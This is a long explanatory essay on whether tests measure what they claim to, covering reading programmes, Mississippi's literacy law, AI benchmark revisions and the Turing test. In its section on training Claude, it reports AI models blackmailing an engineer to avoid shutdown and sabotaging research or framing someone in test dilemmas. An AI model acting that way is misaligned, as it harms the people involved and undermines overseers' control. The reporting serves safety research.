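Kim's team wrote its own vocabulary and science reading tests, which is common in education research. In *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (2016), Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin compared 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes and found that effects were about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent ones.

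In *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) found larger effects on tests made by people with a stake in the programme than on independent tests, even after adjusting for study quality and programme type. Without the adjustment for quality, the comparison could be unfair, because weaker studies might have used more of the home-made tests. Wolf and Harbatkin concluded that the two kinds of test measure constructs that overlap only a little.

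Even an honest developer can write a test that favours the programme. Pupils who have spent weeks on fossils and extinction will do better on questions about those topics than pupils who haven't. Such a test is good for checking whether pupils learned what the lessons taught, but a school that wants better readers needs to know the effect on the state test. In MORE, the effects on vocabulary were four to five times as large as the effect on the state test.

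### Mississippi's rise in fourth-grade reading

Kim's team could assign schools at random, but when a whole state changes its teaching, researchers have to estimate afterwards what would have happened without the change. In Mississippi's case, they disagree sharply about that estimate.

The state passed its Literacy-Based Promotion Act in 2013. Camilli (2026), in *NEPC Review*, describes a set of measures introduced over several years. Schools began testing all pupils' reading three times a year from kindergarten to third grade, and wrote individual plans for struggling pupils. The state trained teachers in the "science of reading", a body of research associated in schools with explicit teaching of phonics, and sent literacy coaches to the weakest schools. From spring 2015, third-graders had to pass a reading test to move up to fourth grade.

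Mississippi ranked 49th in fourth-grade NAEP reading in 2013 and tied for 8th among 53 states and territories in 2024. Its median score was about 11 points below the national public school median in 1998 and slightly above it in 2024. Some of that change came from falling scores elsewhere. Mississippi's scores had also been rising since 2002, so the law can't explain all of the improvement.

Difference-in-differences estimates the law's effect by subtracting the change in a similar place without the law from the change in Mississippi. If Mississippi gained 7 points and its neighbour gained 2, the estimate would be 5. Camilli uses Louisiana, which has similar levels of child poverty and had no third-grade retention rule in those years. The comparison isn't perfect, because until 2017 Louisiana made pupils who failed its state test repeat fourth grade, which affected its fourth-grade results.

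By this method, Mississippi gained an extra 4.8 points on average between 2013 and 2019. The gain was 10.6 points at the 10th percentile, 5.3 at the median and only 0.9 at the 90th. Noah Spencer (2024) used a more formal version of the method in *Comprehensive early literacy policy and the "Mississippi Miracle"* and estimated a gain of about 8.5 points over the same period.

#### The objection about who takes the test

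Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, argue that most of this gain comes from keeping weak readers out of fourth grade. Any average rises if one removes the lowest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the lowest share *p* raises the average by

gain in standard deviations = φ(z) / (1 − p)

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of scores below it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point.

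Mississippi made 9.6 per cent of third-graders repeat the year in 2018–19 and 7.2 per cent in 2022–23. Under the formula, these rates produce gains of about 0.19 and 0.15 standard deviations. Wainer and colleagues put the effect at 0.25 or more because schools also hold pupils back in earlier grades, though the researchers don't know how many. A gain of 0.25 would require removing the lowest 13 or 14 per cent and equals about 9.2 NAEP points, enough to account for the entire improvement.

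Camilli objects that some Mississippi pupils were already repeating third grade before the law, so only the increase matters. He assumes that the rate was 3.3 per cent before the law and that the law added 2.4 percentage points. Schools also don't hold back exactly the pupils who would have scored lowest on NAEP. Removing the lowest 2.4 per cent would raise the average score by 2.36 points, but a simulation in which some low scorers are promoted and some higher scorers are held back gives an increase of 1.07. Spencer also estimates about one point.

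Camilli's assumed increase may be too small, since it implies a total of 5.7 per cent, well below the rates that Wainer and colleagues cite. If the total was 9.6 per cent, the law added 6.3 percentage points instead of 2.4. With that larger increase and the same average score for the pupils removed, the estimate rises to about 3 points, a substantial share of the gain but far below 9.2.

A stronger reply is that retained pupils reach fourth grade a year later, since the law lets a pupil repeat third grade only once. From the second year of the policy, last year's weak readers therefore replace this year's in fourth grade. If the two groups are the same size, retention can raise the average only by improving the returning pupils' scores. If 9.6 per cent of pupils repeat, each would have to score about 96 points higher, more than two and a half standard deviations, to raise the average by 9.2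 points.

The fourth grade of 2015–16 was the first to lose pupils under the new rule, but NAEP didn't test reading in 2016. By the next test, in 2017, the first repeaters had reached fourth grade. Mississippi's NAEP results therefore never reflected only the removal that the formula describes, although a sharp rise in retention from one year to the next could still produce a smaller version of that effect.

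Better teaching of weak readers would raise the 10th percentile most, but so would removing weak readers from the test or testing them when they are a year older. The large gains at the bottom of the distribution therefore don't show whether teaching improved.

#### What else could have raised the scores

Ruling out retention as the main cause doesn't show that the reading lessons worked. In 2015–16 the coaches reached 126 of about 700 schools, and Camilli estimates that each teacher they worked with got 15 to 35 minutes of coaching a week. Wainer and colleagues calculate that the promised extra funding came to about $112 a year for each pupil in kindergarten through third grade. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose similarly, although the law was about reading.

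In the MORE trial, a rise in mathematics scores was evidence that the programme worked, because random assignment made other explanations unlikely. Mississippi had no random assignment, so a similar rise there suggests that something other than reading instruction was helping in both subjects.

Camilli suspects testing. The state revised its test in 2015 to match NAEP more closely, and third-graders spent more than 11 hours on state tests that school year. In the four districts that Bass and Canter studied in *Understanding District and State Testing* (2018), schools also gave third-graders 5 to 12 rounds of local tests a year. In the two low-performing districts, teachers switched from new content to daily test preparation with about a quarter of the year left.

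Some of this may have improved children's reading, and some may only have made NAEP's questions more familiar. NAEP was therefore a less independent check on Mississippi's reforms than if the state had not changed its own test. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gain would remain on a test that differs from both NAEP and the state test.

Eighth-grade results are weaker. Mississippi tied for 42nd in eighth-grade reading in 2024, and most of those pupils had been in third grade in 2018–19, when the reforms were fully in place. Wainer and colleagues treat this as proof that the earlier gains were an illusion, but repeaters also reach eighth grade a year late, so if retention had produced the fourth-grade gain, part of it should have appeared in eighth grade too. The rank also doesn't measure how much the state has improved. Camilli accepts that the gains fade, more in reading than in mathematics,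 and notes that the effects of other programmes fade too. A state copying Mississippi should expect better fourth-grade scores but has little reason to expect better readers at 13.

### Training an AI model to behave well

AI developers can control this kind of check better, because they can train copies of one model in different ways and give every copy the same tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

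Earlier research had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in three such dilemmas, which gave them the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples.

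| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens (short pieces of words) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasons for the good behaviour | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

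The last two look equally good on the test alone, but they differ on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit. The model trained to give advice did best overall, though it was trained on less than 1/28 as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas contained.

The original test was independent for the model trained on advice, because its training examples were conversations in which a person faced the dilemma, while the test required the model to act alone and use software tools. The same test was the target for the models trained on test-like dilemmas, so a low rate of misbehaviour on it was much weaker evidence that they would behave well elsewhere.

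Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When a model had to act by itself, it relied on what it had learned about AI characters from other text, including science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training on examples that closely resemble the test can fix the behaviour in similar scenarios without fixing it elsewhere. Training on advice about many kinds of dilemma, with reasons, gives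 the model something it can apply more widely.

The quality of the reasons seems to matter a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The advice format achieved very little without this step. When the researchers left it out, misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

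Other training also carried over. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behaved admirably. A large, well-constructed set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Adding descriptions of unneeded software tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, but less.

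This is clearer evidence about cause than the evidence from Mississippi, but Anthropic built both the test and the audit, so the audit is independent of the training examples but not of the company. The experiments mainly used Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that good results on both measures can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations that neither covers.

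Training directly on test-like cases can also remove the warning sign while leaving the problem in place, and the developer then needs a new test to find what the old one would have detected. Kutasov and colleagues still consider such training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. In that case the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix.

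### When an independent test misleads

An independent test can be too imprecise to detect a real improvement. *Scaling a National Model of Reading Engagement (MORE)* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a new trial of MORE that will involve 55 schools and about 5,500 pupils. Its designers calculated that the trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.165 standard deviations, but the earlier effects on the state reading test were 0.11 and 0.12. If "reliably" means four times out of five, as it usually does, the trial has only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the earlier ones. A statistically insignificant result would therefore be weak evidence that the programme had failed.

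Researchers can also check too early. The 2021 report on MORE found gains in vocabulary and argumentative writing, but no significant effect on general reading comprehension. If Kim's team had stopped there, they would have missed the programme's effect on the state test, which appeared only after three years of lessons.

Tests of the same construct also disagree. *Rethinking Reading*, an article in an American Federation of Teachers magazine, cites a study of children who scored in the bottom tenth on one reading comprehension test. On average, they had only a 43 per cent chance of being in the bottom tenth on each of three other tests. One reason is that the tests use passages on different topics, and children know more about some topics than others. A programme could therefore succeed on one independent test and fail on another without either result being a mistake, which is a good reason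 to use more than one test.

A precise and independent test can still mislead if the group of people taking it changes. Wainer and colleagues give the example of New Orleans, where Hurricane Katrina displaced about a third of the pupils from the poorest areas. Average scores rose at once, although no pupil had improved. In El Paso, officials kept Mexican transfer students, who tended to score lower, from taking the state's tenth-grade test. Switching to another test wouldn't have exposed either change, because the same pupils would have been missing from that one too.

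Randomised trials have a milder version of this problem. Kim's trial included 2,870 pupils, but Youth Today reports only about 1,000 in each group for the third-grade comparison. If so, nearly a third had dropped out, and the estimate would be wrong if the pupils who left one group were weaker than those who left the other.

The surest protection is to define the group before the programme starts and test everyone in it, wherever they end up. For retention laws, that means comparing children of the same age instead of the same grade. This matters beyond Mississippi because 18 states had passed third-grade retention laws or were about to introduce them by 2025, according to Ford School of Public Policy's *Jacob and Weiland raise concerns about potential bias in traditional retention studies* (2026). NAEP's long-term trend assessment samples children by age, so it can include a nine-year-old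 who is repeating third grade, but it doesn't report results for individual states.

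## Repairing and replacing AI benchmarks

When an AI benchmark no longer gives useful information, its developers have five main choices. They can combine them, but each has a cost.

| Choice | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the faulty items | The construct and the format | Old answers need regrading, and top models may still be at the ceiling |
| Write harder items of the same kind | The format, and usually the name of the construct | Expert time, and a break in the trend |
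| Keep the items secret | The value of a high score as evidence of ability | Outsiders can't look for faults |
| Widen the tasks | The link to what people want from AI | The construct changes |
| Retire the benchmark | Time and money for better tests | Comparison with older models |

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a habit of replacing a benchmark with a harder version once its top scores bunch together. For example, MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and SWE-Bench Pro replaced SWE-bench.

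Harder items get more expensive as models improve, according to Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They model how well an item separates the leading systems as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The term z runs from 0, for an item nobody has seen, to 1, for one that models or their developers can fully predict. The function φ peaks where difficulty matches ability, because an item that all the leading models pass, or all fail, can't separate them. An item of ideal difficulty with z = 0.6 keeps only 40 per cent of its value. As c rises, developers need harder items, and Esposito and Zhang assume that each increase in difficulty costs more than the last because fewer experts can write such items.

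That is assumed, not measured, but a recent coding benchmark shows how much work can be involved. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks for the benchmark's first version and spent over 40 hours on each.

Secrecy lowers z, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors like those in SWE-bench Verified. Esposito and Zhang would keep the items secret and publish the procedures for writing and reviewing them. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps most questions private in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and of how often models make things up. It releases a subset chosen so that models score about the same on the public and private questions. If models later score higher on the public questions, leaked answers will be a likely cause.

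### Correcting CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives the code and data behind a paper, runs the analysis and answers questions about the results. The original benchmark has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, each at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent has to work out how to install the software from only the project's introductory notes.

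The best agents scored about 20 per cent on CORE-Bench when it came out in 2024. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent using CORE-Agent, the scaffold that the benchmark's team applied to every model. Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and it scored 78 per cent. After Carlini also noticed grading errors, the team checked the answers by hand, accepted eight that the automatic grader had rejected and removed one impossible task, which brought the score to 95 per cent. Claude's score more than doubled in about a week without any change to the model.

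| Test | Scaffold | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard, automatic grading | CORE-Agent | 42% |
| CORE-Bench Hard, automatic grading | Claude Code | 78% |
| CORE-Bench Hard, corrected by hand | Claude Code | 95% |
| Version 1.1 | CORE-Agent | 82% |
| Version 1.1 | Claude Code | 90% |

No single scaffold is fair to every model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent (51 per cent) than in Claude Code (42 per cent). The team had assumed it could compare models by putting them all in the same scaffold, but Kapoor concluded that this assumption might no longer hold.

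#### Why the faults stayed hidden

The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range contained only that number, so an agent failed if its answer differed by a rounding error. This hardly mattered in 2024, because most agents got stuck installing incompatible software and never produced an answer.

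Stronger agents also found shortcuts. One task required the name of the blue line on a graph. An agent could guess it without running the analysis, because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. In another, it could get the answer by counting rows in a data file.

Nadgir and colleagues had language models search the agents' logs for such problems, then checked the results by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had some fault. The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to make version 1.1, which has 39 tasks. The new version keeps the original construct, but only 14 of its tasks come from the original unaltered.

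The corrections made high scores more believable but no rarer, so the benchmark still couldn't rank the leading agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent on version 1.1, and several other agents missed only one task.

Changing versions also makes progress harder to follow. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 rose from 42 to 82 per cent, but different tasks, better grading and changes in how the team ran the agent could all have contributed. Scores on only the 14 unaltered tasks would help to separate these causes. The old leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a hand-corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. The other agents keep their automatic grades, so some of the lead that Opus 4.5 with Claude Code holds may come from the extra checking.

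#### New fields and new measures

A model can do well on a benchmark because developers have adjusted their agents to its quirks. To check for this, Nadgir and colleagues built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"). Its 19 tasks come mostly from fields the original CORE-Bench didn't cover: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science.

They ran 12 agents on it, all using OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold but with different models and settings. The agents averaged 94.0 per cent on version 1.1 and 90.8 per cent on the new set, a drop smaller than the value of one task. Individual scores moved in both directions, with GPT-5.3-Codex falling from 97.4 to 89.5 per cent and GPT-5.2 rising from 94.9 to 100.

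The ability evidently extends beyond the original fields, but the check was mild. The new tasks have the same format as the old ones, and the team wrote most of them at the same time. The team also removed five after examining tasks that agents had failed, and looking for faults in failed tasks tends to raise scores.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that a benchmark can stay useful after its accuracy scores saturate. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both reached 97.4 per cent, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 per cent less to run. In repeated trials, agents solved 93 per cent of tasks but reported an average confidence of only 32 per cent. These results could matter a great deal to someone choosing an agent. But cost and how well agents judge their own success are different constructs from the ability to reproduce research, and the leaders remain tied on that ability.

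The researchers also measured whether agents help people. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger because five of those sessions reached the three-hour limit. The participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they had help, which could have influenced their speed. Even so, the experiment measures something closer to what a laboratory wants to know than a more precise accuracy score would.

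### Epoch AI's old recipe

CORE-Bench kept the same type of task, and its scores ran out of room to improve. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this now generally happens to a familiar kind of benchmark, whose tasks use only text, take an expert several hours at most, are easy to grade, and are ones on which human experts beat AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was designed with all four features and remained difficult for a long time, but the top models have now saturated it. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of the four features.

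| Ingredient given up | Example | Effect on the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to the steps in an IKEA manual | Adds sight and spatial reasoning |
| Short tasks | Playing a long run of card games, or writing a C compiler | Adds planning, memory and learning from experience |
| Easy grading | Publishing a law review article | Adds quality as experts judge it |
| Human experts ahead | Solving open mathematics problems | Replaces matching experts with finding something new |

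The top models scored about 40 per cent on the furniture task, which people seem able to do in well under half an hour. A model may fail it because of poor vision rather than poor reasoning, so a low score after years of high scores on text tasks wouldn't mean that reasoning had got worse.

Longer tasks are closer to real work, but the scaffold can affect the result in more ways. They also cost more to write and run, so a benchmark may have fewer of them and a wider margin of error. Long tasks aren't necessarily difficult, either. On GraphWalks, a test of keeping track of large amounts of data, Claude Mythos scored 80 per cent, while earlier models had scored below 40.

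For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using the methods people already use to judge each other. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for contestants, which had been in use for decades. A short-story prize would be a looser measure because winning depends on the judges' taste and on who else enters, so winners from different years may not be equally good.

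The largest change is to set tasks that no human has completed. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. Nobody knows how hard such a problem is until someone solves it, so a model's failure is difficult to interpret and a percentage score means little. Epoch AI accepts that each problem works better as a case study. Optimisation tasks are easier to score because a model can keep improving on the best human result, for example by making a program run faster.

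Epoch AI wants to keep some reasoning tests. An agent may fail at a long, realistic project because it reasoned badly, misread a picture or lost track of its plan, and the final score doesn't show which. A narrower test can identify the cause, even if it can no longer be used to rank the best models.

### An index that changes under the same name

Many people follow AI progress through a composite score instead of a single benchmark. One such score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of results on several evaluations, so Artificial Analysis can replace saturated evaluations while keeping the name and the 100-point scale. Version 5, released on 27 October 2026, changed most of the index's contents.

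| Change in version 5 | Evaluations | Weight in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | GDPval-AA v2.1, SciCode, AA-LCR v1.1 | – |
| Added | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 30% |
| Revised | HLE-Diamond (replacing Humanity's Last Exam), AA-Omniscience v1.1, CritPt v2 | 35% |
| Kept | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 35% |

Even the evaluations that stayed were recent. Artificial Analysis had added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf on 4 September, when it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. Three days later, it added AutomationBench-AA and a new version of Terminal-Bench. All nine evaluations in version 5 had been added or changed since the start of September.

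Some of the changes altered what the benchmarks measure. Many coding benchmarks count a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. In FrontierCode, the solution must be one that the project's maintainers would accept, so "coding" now includes writing code that others can read and build on. This is probably closer to what employers mean by coding, but a lower score on FrontierCode does not mean that a model has become worse at passing tests.

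Other changes mainly spread the models' scores further apart. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 72 to 61 per cent. If both models can solve all 30 dropped questions, they would score about 84 and 78 per cent on the full set. Dropping them would then widen the gap from 6 points to 11 without any change in the models.

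A similar effect may explain why open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell further behind the overall leader in the new index. The best of them trailed by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. Harder tasks are a more likely cause than private tests, because the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are not among the private evaluations. Private tests are the other possible cause, because 60 per cent of the new index uses questions or answers that developers can't see, and older public tests could have inflated the scores of models trained on them.

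#### Whether older models got new scores

When Artificial Analysis made a small correction to its grading in August 2026, it updated every published result, and most models' scores moved by less than a point. But Globaia, a website that had used Artificial Analysis's index to chart progress since 2023, found that version 5 covered only the newest models, and switched to an index from Epoch AI. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists "N/A" for any model without a version 5 score, even if it had one under version 4.3.2.

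The top score was 51 when Artificial Analysis released version 4 in January 2026 and 58 when it released version 5 in October. The two scores come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show how much AI improved. On the day it released version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to put models from different years on one scale.

The company had tried to avoid such breaks. In September it explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during a run of major model launches, but then decided that the models were improving too fast to wait. An index has to change to keep separating the best models, but frequent changes make it impossible to track a trend. Publishing two indexes is a sensible solution, as long as people quote the right one.

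### Benchmarks that don't define what they measure

To check whether a new version of a benchmark measures the same thing as the old one, developers need a statement of what the old one measured. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often developers state this. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

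- 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure.
- Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, often because the term had several competing meanings. Only about 41 per cent of all the papers therefore gave a widely accepted definition.
- 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity.
- 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

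These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Practice may also have improved since 2024. But the figure for statistics is too low for reviewer disagreement to explain. Without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether a benchmark is saturated.

If a benchmark's developers don't define what it measures, nobody can later show that a revision changed the target. Suppose that a "mathematical reasoning" benchmark draws its questions from the AIME, an American competition that bans calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that such an exam uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The developers then publish a second version with much larger numbers, and scores fall. If the original paper had defined mathematical reasoning as finding a method of solution,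 apart from calculation, the new version would include something irrelevant. If it had defined mathematical reasoning as reaching correct answers to any problem of that type, the new version would fill a gap. Without a definition, the revision fits both descriptions.

A contested definition is much less harmful, because people who reject a company's definition of "harmlessness" can still use it to check whether next year's test covers the same behaviour.

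Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who revises a dataset explain each change and report scores on both versions. *ECBD* (2024), a method for designing benchmarks, includes a worksheet where developers define each capability and explain how it differs from similar ones. If they fill it in before seeing any results, their answers can later be used to challenge their claims.

### Do benchmarks come to define the ability?

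Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks gradually redefine the abilities they measure, which he considers a deeper problem than missing definitions. Researchers treat a good score as evidence of an ability such as reasoning, then build systems to raise the score. When those systems succeed, the benchmark's version of reasoning becomes the accepted one, and researchers overlook whatever it left out.

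Goodhart's law assumes a fixed target, but here the target changes to match the measure. In Golembiewski's terms, this would be an unannounced and perhaps unnoticed gamma change.

Kalaitzidis illustrates the charge with a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They suggest counting how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task compared with a human, and how many hours of speech it needs to acquire language at a child's level. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both without learning from live feedback, which the proposal treats as part of autonomous learning. He proposes instead to interrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffers, because if it doesn't, the system was relying on something else.

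That objection works because the proposal makes a claim about how a machine learns. Many claims about AI are only about results. For example, a company that wants working software can test whether the code works in unfamiliar projects without knowing what goes on inside the model. Kalaitzidis accepts that his method applies only to abilities that people have described in terms of mechanism.

His broader claim is that a field can't see these limits from within. Two recent cases count against it, because people inside the field noticed what a successful benchmark had left out. When Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved, he also listed ways real reproduction may be harder: the benchmark included only code that ran in under 45 minutes, and it required reproducing particular results rather than whole papers. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, built FrontierCode because code can pass tests and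 still not be worth accepting.

The results on CORE-Bench also fit poorly with the prediction that systems built for a benchmark will fail outside it. Agents did nearly as well in new scientific fields, and they halved the time people needed for papers outside the benchmark. But those papers were similar to the benchmark's tasks, so agents could still do worse on less similar work.

Kalaitzidis says he would be proved wrong if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method. His paper contains one worked example and no experiments, so nobody could check this from it. A fair trial would be to score a set of systems on both kinds of test and compare how well the scores predict performance on unfamiliar work. Until someone runs this trial, a modest version of his charge is more credible, that benchmarks shape what researchers work on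 and what they call progress but don't prevent them from noticing how this differs from real progress.

### Moving the goalposts for machine intelligence

People have redefined their targets most openly in the debate over whether machines can think. Alan Turing considered that question too vague to discuss, so in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

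Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's test with five-minute conversations in 2025. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular kind of person, and 36 per cent of the time when they hadn't. Whether the model passed therefore depended heavily on acting, which is poor evidence for or against intelligence.

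Something similar had happened with chess. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, he concluded that playing chess well did not require deep thought.

Critics call this moving the goalposts, because no result could count in a machine's favour if people thought less of a test each time a machine passed it. They also see a double standard, because people readily credit each other with intelligence based on conversation, chess or exam results. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already generally intelligent in the sense that mattered, since they could handle a wide range of tasks they hadn't been specifically trained to do.

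Defenders reply that passing a test is evidence of intelligence only if the test can't be passed without it, and that people often discover other ways to pass only when a machine uses one. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes a related distinction between a model's performance on a test and its competence in the ability the test is meant to measure.

Each side is partly right, as a calculation shows. Suppose someone gives a machine a 10 per cent chance of having common sense, and thinks that a machine with common sense would certainly pass a particular test while one without it would pass only 5 per cent of the time. A pass should then raise her estimate to 69 per cent. If she later learns that half of all machines without common sense could pass by exploiting patterns in the wording, the estimate falls to 18 per cent. She is right to lower it, but it should still be above the original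 10 per cent. She also needs a reason for the revision that doesn't depend on already believing that machines lack common sense.

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an improvement on the Turing test. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "small". The test taker has to say what "it" refers to, and changing that one word changes the answer. Levesque and his colleagues hoped this would defeat systems that relied on word statistics.

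By 2019, language models trained on similar problems got more than 90 per cent right. But when Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote a much larger set of such problems and filtered out those with telltale word patterns, the best systems scored no more than 79 per cent, while people scored 94. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped design the original challenge, later co-wrote a paper arguing that systems had beaten it without acquiring general common sense.

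That defence relied on machines' failures, and such evidence becomes outdated as models improve. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on the larger set in 2023. Epoch AI notes that leading models still get some trick questions wrong, for example by recommending that someone walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. It compares these mistakes to human cognitive biases and finds them increasingly rare. By May 2026, the best models scored close to the human average on SimpleBench, a collection of such questions. Anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent because it makes these errors has to explain why the same errors don't disqualify people.

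The dispute over ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, is easier to judge because its creator, François Chollet, had already stated what he wanted to measure. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on the first set of puzzles in December 2024, using a great deal of computing power. Chollet denied that this made it generally intelligent, and his organisation released new sets in 2025 and 2026. He had grounds for replacing the test because his definition had not changed and had included efficiency from the start.

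Chollet has also said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This answers the complaint that no result would ever satisfy him, but the standard is peculiar, because a system could outperform experts at nearly everything else and still not qualify if one such type of task remained.

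## Changing what counts as reading

Researchers disagree about whether reading means recognising printed words, understanding a text or making use of it. The definition used affects how many children appear to be failing, even when no child's reading has changed.

### The simple view of reading

In 1986 Philip Gough and William Tunmer proposed a formula that became known as the simple view of reading:

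reading comprehension = word recognition × language comprehension

Word recognition is the ability to turn print into words, and language comprehension is the ability to understand those words when you hear them. Each runs from 0 (no ability) to 1 (perfect). Gough and Tunmer multiplied the two because neither is any use without the other. A child who can't recognise printed words gets nothing from a page, however well she understands speech. Someone who can pronounce Finnish but doesn't know the language can read a Finnish newspaper aloud and understand none of it.

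Four imaginary pupils show how much depends on the definition.

| Pupil | Word recognition | Language comprehension | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Cara | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Dev | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Suppose a pupil needs a score of 0.6 to pass. If "reading" means comprehension, Ana, Ben and Cara fail. If it means only word recognition, only Ben fails. If it means comprehension and the ability to judge an author's evidence, all four pupils, including Dev, might fail.

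Ana and Ben have the same comprehension score but need different help. Raising Ana's word recognition by 0.1 would add 0.05 to her comprehension, while raising her language comprehension by 0.1 would add 0.09. For Ben the gains are reversed. A teacher who sees only the comprehension score can't tell which of them needs phonics.

### Narrowing reading to word recognition

In 2007 Alan Kamhi, who studies language and reading disabilities, argued that the long-running reading crisis in the United States "can be eliminated" by defining reading as word recognition alone. He called this the narrow view. In a later article, he contrasted it with the broad view, which counts comprehension as part of reading. The national results looked dismal under the broad view. About 70 per cent of pupils never reached NAEP's Proficient level, and more than a third were below Basic, a share that had barely moved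 in 25 years.

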